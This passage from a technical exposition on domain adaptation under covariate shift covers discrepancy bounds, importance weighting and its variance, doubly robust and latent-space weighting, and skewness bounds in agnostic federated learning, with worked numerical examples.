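The discrepancy between the two distributions compares hypotheses only with each other, so we can estimate it from unlabelled inputs, using the discrepancy between the two samples. The error of this estimate is a uniform gap, which we can bound with Rademacher averages. For the linear predictors with B = R = 1 and the absolute loss |h − h′|, 10,000 inputs from each distribution are enough to estimate the discrepancy to within 0.14 with 95% confidence.

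Let h_P and h_Q be the best hypotheses for the two distributions, and suppose that the loss is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, as the absolute loss does. To bound the risk of h under Q, we go from h to h_Q, switch from Q to P at the cost of the discrepancy, and then go through h_P. This gives

R_Q(h) ≤ R_Q(h_Q) + E_P ℓ(h, h_P) + E_P ℓ(h_P, h_Q) + disc(P, Q).

More data can reduce the second term by bringing h closer to h_P, and can make the estimate of the discrepancy more accurate. But the discrepancy itself depends only on the two distributions and the class, so it does not shrink with n. In the example where all the training inputs lie on the left, it is 0.5, because two of the classifiers agree on the left and disagree on the right. If the class contained only the two constant classifiers, the discrepancy would be zero and the training data would be enough, even though the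 weights would still not exist.

The discrepancy can also be too pessimistic. When 1% of the training inputs are on the right, it is 0.49, even though weighting removes the bias completely and leaves an effective sample of 400. Mansour and colleagues therefore suggest weighting the training points to minimise the discrepancy. For threshold classifiers on a line, the best weight for each training point is the fraction of test inputs between it and the next training point to its right. But if two hypotheses disagree only in a region with no training points, no weights can lower the discrepancy below the fraction of test inputs in that region.

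Taking the maximum over only good hypotheses would give a smaller penalty, as localisation does for the Rademacher average. However, *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023) points out that such local discrepancies cannot be estimated in the standard setting.

### Localisation under shift

For a fast rate, the variance of the weighted excess loss under P must be small whenever the excess risk under Q is small. Let g be the excess loss relative to the best hypothesis for Q, and let e = E_Q g. The weighted excess loss wg has mean e under P, and its second moment is

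E_P[w²g²] = E_Q[w g²].

If the usual condition E_Q g² ≤ ce holds, the right-hand side is at most Wce, so the constant in the variance condition rises from c to Wc. For a fixed hypothesis with c = 4, the earlier bound of 0.0024 at n = 10,000 becomes 0.12 when W = 50.

If the weights are unbounded but have a finite moment of order q, a version of Hölder's inequality that Cortes and colleagues use for losses also applies to excess losses bounded by 1, and it bounds the second moment by a constant times e^((q−2)/(q−1)). The calculation for intermediate variance conditions then gives the rate n^(−(1−1/q)). This is the slow rate 1/√n when q = 2 and n^(−2/3) when q = 3.

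The second moment alone does not give a fast rate here because two hypotheses might differ only in a rare region with huge weights. This cannot happen in some classes, such as a k-dimensional class whose basis functions φⱼ are orthonormal under Q and bounded by 1 in absolute value. The signed average of wφⱼ then has mean square E_P[w²φⱼ²]/n, which is at most E w²/n. The earlier argument for k-dimensional classes therefore gives a critical radius of order k E w²/n, the usual radius at the effective sample size.

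Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, prove a result of this kind for kernels. They assume that the true regression function has a finite kernel norm, that the eigenfunctions are bounded by 1 and that the noise is not too small. Their estimator adds a penalty on the norm to the weighted squared loss, with weights truncated at √(n E w²). For a true function of norm 1 and noise variance σ², its squared error under Q is of the order of the smallest r that satisfies

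C √( (σ² E w² ln³n / n) Σ min(r, λⱼ) ) ≤ r/2,

where the λⱼ are the eigenvalues of the kernel under Q and C is a constant. This is the earlier eigenvalue bound with n divided by σ² E w² ln³n. For eigenvalues j⁻², the error is of order (σ² E w²/n)^(2/3), up to logarithms, so a second moment of 25 multiplies it by about 8.5. The logarithms are far from negligible, since ln³n is about 2,600 at a million examples.

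For a kernel with D nonzero eigenvalues, the rate is D E w²/n, up to logarithms. Ma and colleagues contrast this with a rate of √(D E w²/n), which they derive from earlier work by Cortes and colleagues. With D = 10, E w² = 25 and n = 10,000, the two expressions are 0.025 and 0.16.

Ma and colleagues show that weighting is unnecessary for this problem when the weights are bounded by W. Ordinary kernel ridge regression, which penalises the squared norm, achieves the best possible rate up to a logarithmic factor, with W in place of E w². One needs W only to choose the penalty, which should be weaker when W is larger.

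Minimising the squared error over functions of norm at most 1 can do much worse, even if the true function has norm 1. For eigenvalues j⁻² and some pairs of distributions, its error is at least of order W³/n², while the best possible order is (W/n)^(2/3). At n = 1,000,000 and W = 10,000, these are 1 and 0.046, ignoring constants. Both methods are optimal without a shift, but under a shift the closest fit to the data from P can be far from the truth under Q, and good estimates may need a much larger norm than the true function.

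### Weights estimated from data

The true weights are rarely available. If we train with estimates ŵ, the difference between the risk under Q and the weighted empirical risk splits into two parts, as Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, explain:

E_P[(w − ŵ)ℓ] + ( E_P[ŵℓ] − weighted empirical risk ).

The bracket is an ordinary gap, which uniform convergence can control. The bias term before it is at most E_P|w − ŵ| for losses in [0,1]. If the weights are wrong by 0.1 on average, the bias can be as large as 0.1, regardless of the number of labelled examples. In experiments, Enabe and Provasi found that coverage worsened as the distribution of labels shifted, a shift that violates the assumption behind the weights.

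Adil and Błasiok study how accurate the weights must be to estimate the mean under Q of one unknown function with values in [−1, 1]. They prove that estimating the two densities separately and dividing them can work, although many researchers believed it would not because a small error in the denominator can cause a large error in the ratio. Their method discards examples whose estimated ratio exceeds W. If the estimate of Q's density has total variation error ε, that of P's has error ε/W, and the true ratio rarely exceeds W/4 on test inputs, then about W²/ε² labelled examples are enough to estimate the mean with an error of order ε. They also analyse logistic regression, which estimates the ratio by learning to tell training inputs from test inputs. The sample size in that guarantee includes a factor of ε^(−8), which is 100 million at ε = 0.1.

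Doubly robust adaptation makes errors in the weights less harmful by adding a preliminary estimate f̂ of the regression function. It chooses h to minimise

(1/n) Σ ŵ(xᵢ) [ (yᵢ − h(xᵢ))² − (f̂(xᵢ) − h(xᵢ))² ] + average of (f̂(x) − h(x))² over unlabelled test inputs.

If the weights are correct, the two terms that contain f̂ cancel in expectation for any f̂. If f̂ is the true regression function, the expectation of the square bracket at a given input is the noise variance. The noise variance does not depend on h, so errors in the weights do not affect the choice of h.

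According to *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*, the excess risk is at most 4 times the product of the two estimates' root mean square errors under P, plus Rademacher averages under both distributions and terms of order 1/√n. The theorem assumes bounded outcomes and estimates, and a class that contains the true regression function. If both errors are of order n^(−1/4), their product is of order 1/√n. For correct parametric models, the paper proves a rate of 1/n. The general bound multiplies the Rademacher average under P by the largest estimated weight instead of using the second moment. With weights up to 50, a Rademacher average of 0.01 and f̂ bounded by 1, that term alone is 8.

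Unbounded weights are not always hard to estimate. Xu, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, obtain nearly optimal rates for neural network estimators when the weights have roughly exponential tails under P. For example, if P is the exponential distribution with mean 1 and Q is the gamma distribution with shape 2, then w(x) = x. This weight is unbounded, but its second moment under P is only 2.

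With such tails, weights above a multiple of ln n contribute almost nothing, so the squared error of an unweighted regression under Q is at most about ln n times its error under P, up to constants and a small remainder. In simulations, Xu and colleagues found that unweighted estimators could beat weighted ones that used the true ratio. This requires a class that can approximate the regression function well. If we fit a straight line to a curve, the best line for P may be a poor choice for Q even with unlimited data, and weighting can correct this. The doubly robust theorem does not cover that case because it assumes the class is correct.

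Weights can also vary because of features that are irrelevant to the labels. If one such feature is Gaussian, independent of the others, and shifts by one standard deviation, E w² rises by a factor of e. Ten of them multiply it by about 22,000 and reduce 10,000 examples to an effective sample of less than one. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, first learn a d-dimensional representation of the p-dimensional input and then weight by the density ratio of the representations. If the representation keeps everything relevant to the label, its ratio is the average of w over all training inputs with the same representation. This averaging cannot increase the second moment, and it removes the contribution of the irrelevant features.

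For n labelled examples, at least as many unlabelled ones and functions with smoothness β, their bound on the excess logistic loss improves from order n^(−β/(2β+p)) to n^(−β/(2β+d)), up to logarithms. With β = 2, p = 100, d = 4 and a million examples, the rate falls from 0.77 to 0.03, before constants. This assumes regularity conditions, including density ratios bounded above and away from zero, and a representation that loses no relevant information. If the representation does lose relevant information, the bound has additional terms for that loss and for any resulting difference in how the labels depend on the representation. In tests on six datasets, the method had the highest mean accuracy among four variants.

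### Unknown mixtures of known sources

Sometimes the learner has labelled data from several sources but does not know how often each will occur at test time. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, study this problem for models trained on data from many clients, such as mobile phones. Source k supplies nₖ of the n examples, and the test distribution is a mixture of the sources with unknown proportions λₖ. The learner minimises the largest risk over the mixtures considered possible.

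For given proportions, each example from source k has weight λₖn/nₖ, and the mean square of the weights is

s = n Σ λₖ²/nₖ.

Mohri and colleagues call s the skewness. It is 1 when the test proportions match those in the training data. Suppose three sources supply 9,000, 900 and 100 examples. An equal mixture has a skewness of about 12.5 and an effective sample size of 800. If all the test data come from the smallest source, s is 100 and the effective sample size is 100. With no restriction on the proportions, the largest skewness is always n divided by the size of the smallest source. (The paper's text omits the factor n.)

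The bound holds for all hypotheses and all allowed mixtures at once. For losses in [0,1], the risk exceeds its weighted sample version by at most

2 Rad_λ(F) + ε + √( s ln(N/δ) / 2n ),

where Rad_λ(F) is the Rademacher average of the weighted losses. For linear predictors, it is at most LBR√(s/n). N is the number of mixtures in a cover of the allowed proportions at radius ε, so a covering number returns here, but for a small set of proportions instead of the hypothesis class.

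The confidence term contains the mean square weight even though the proof uses McDiarmid's inequality. When the weights depended on random inputs, any example could receive the largest weight. Here the source of each example is fixed in advance, so McDiarmid's inequality can use a separate limit for each one, and the squares of these limits sum to s/n.

Training on the pooled data can be a poor choice under these conditions, even with unlimited data. Mohri and colleagues give an example with one input and two equally large sources, where the label is always 1 in the first source and a fair coin flip in the second. Minimising cross-entropy on the pooled data gives label 1 a probability of 3/4, and this prediction has a loss of 0.84 on the second source. Predicting a probability of 1/2 lowers the worst loss to 0.69 but raises the loss on the first source from 0.29 to 0.69.

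If the test distribution is not one of the allowed mixtures, the bound needs another term, the L1 distance from the test distribution to the nearest allowed mixture. Like the discrepancy, this distance does not shrink with more source data. Allowing more mixtures can reduce it but may also raise the largest skewness. When there are many clients, Mohri and colleagues suggest grouping them into larger domains so that no domain has too few examples.
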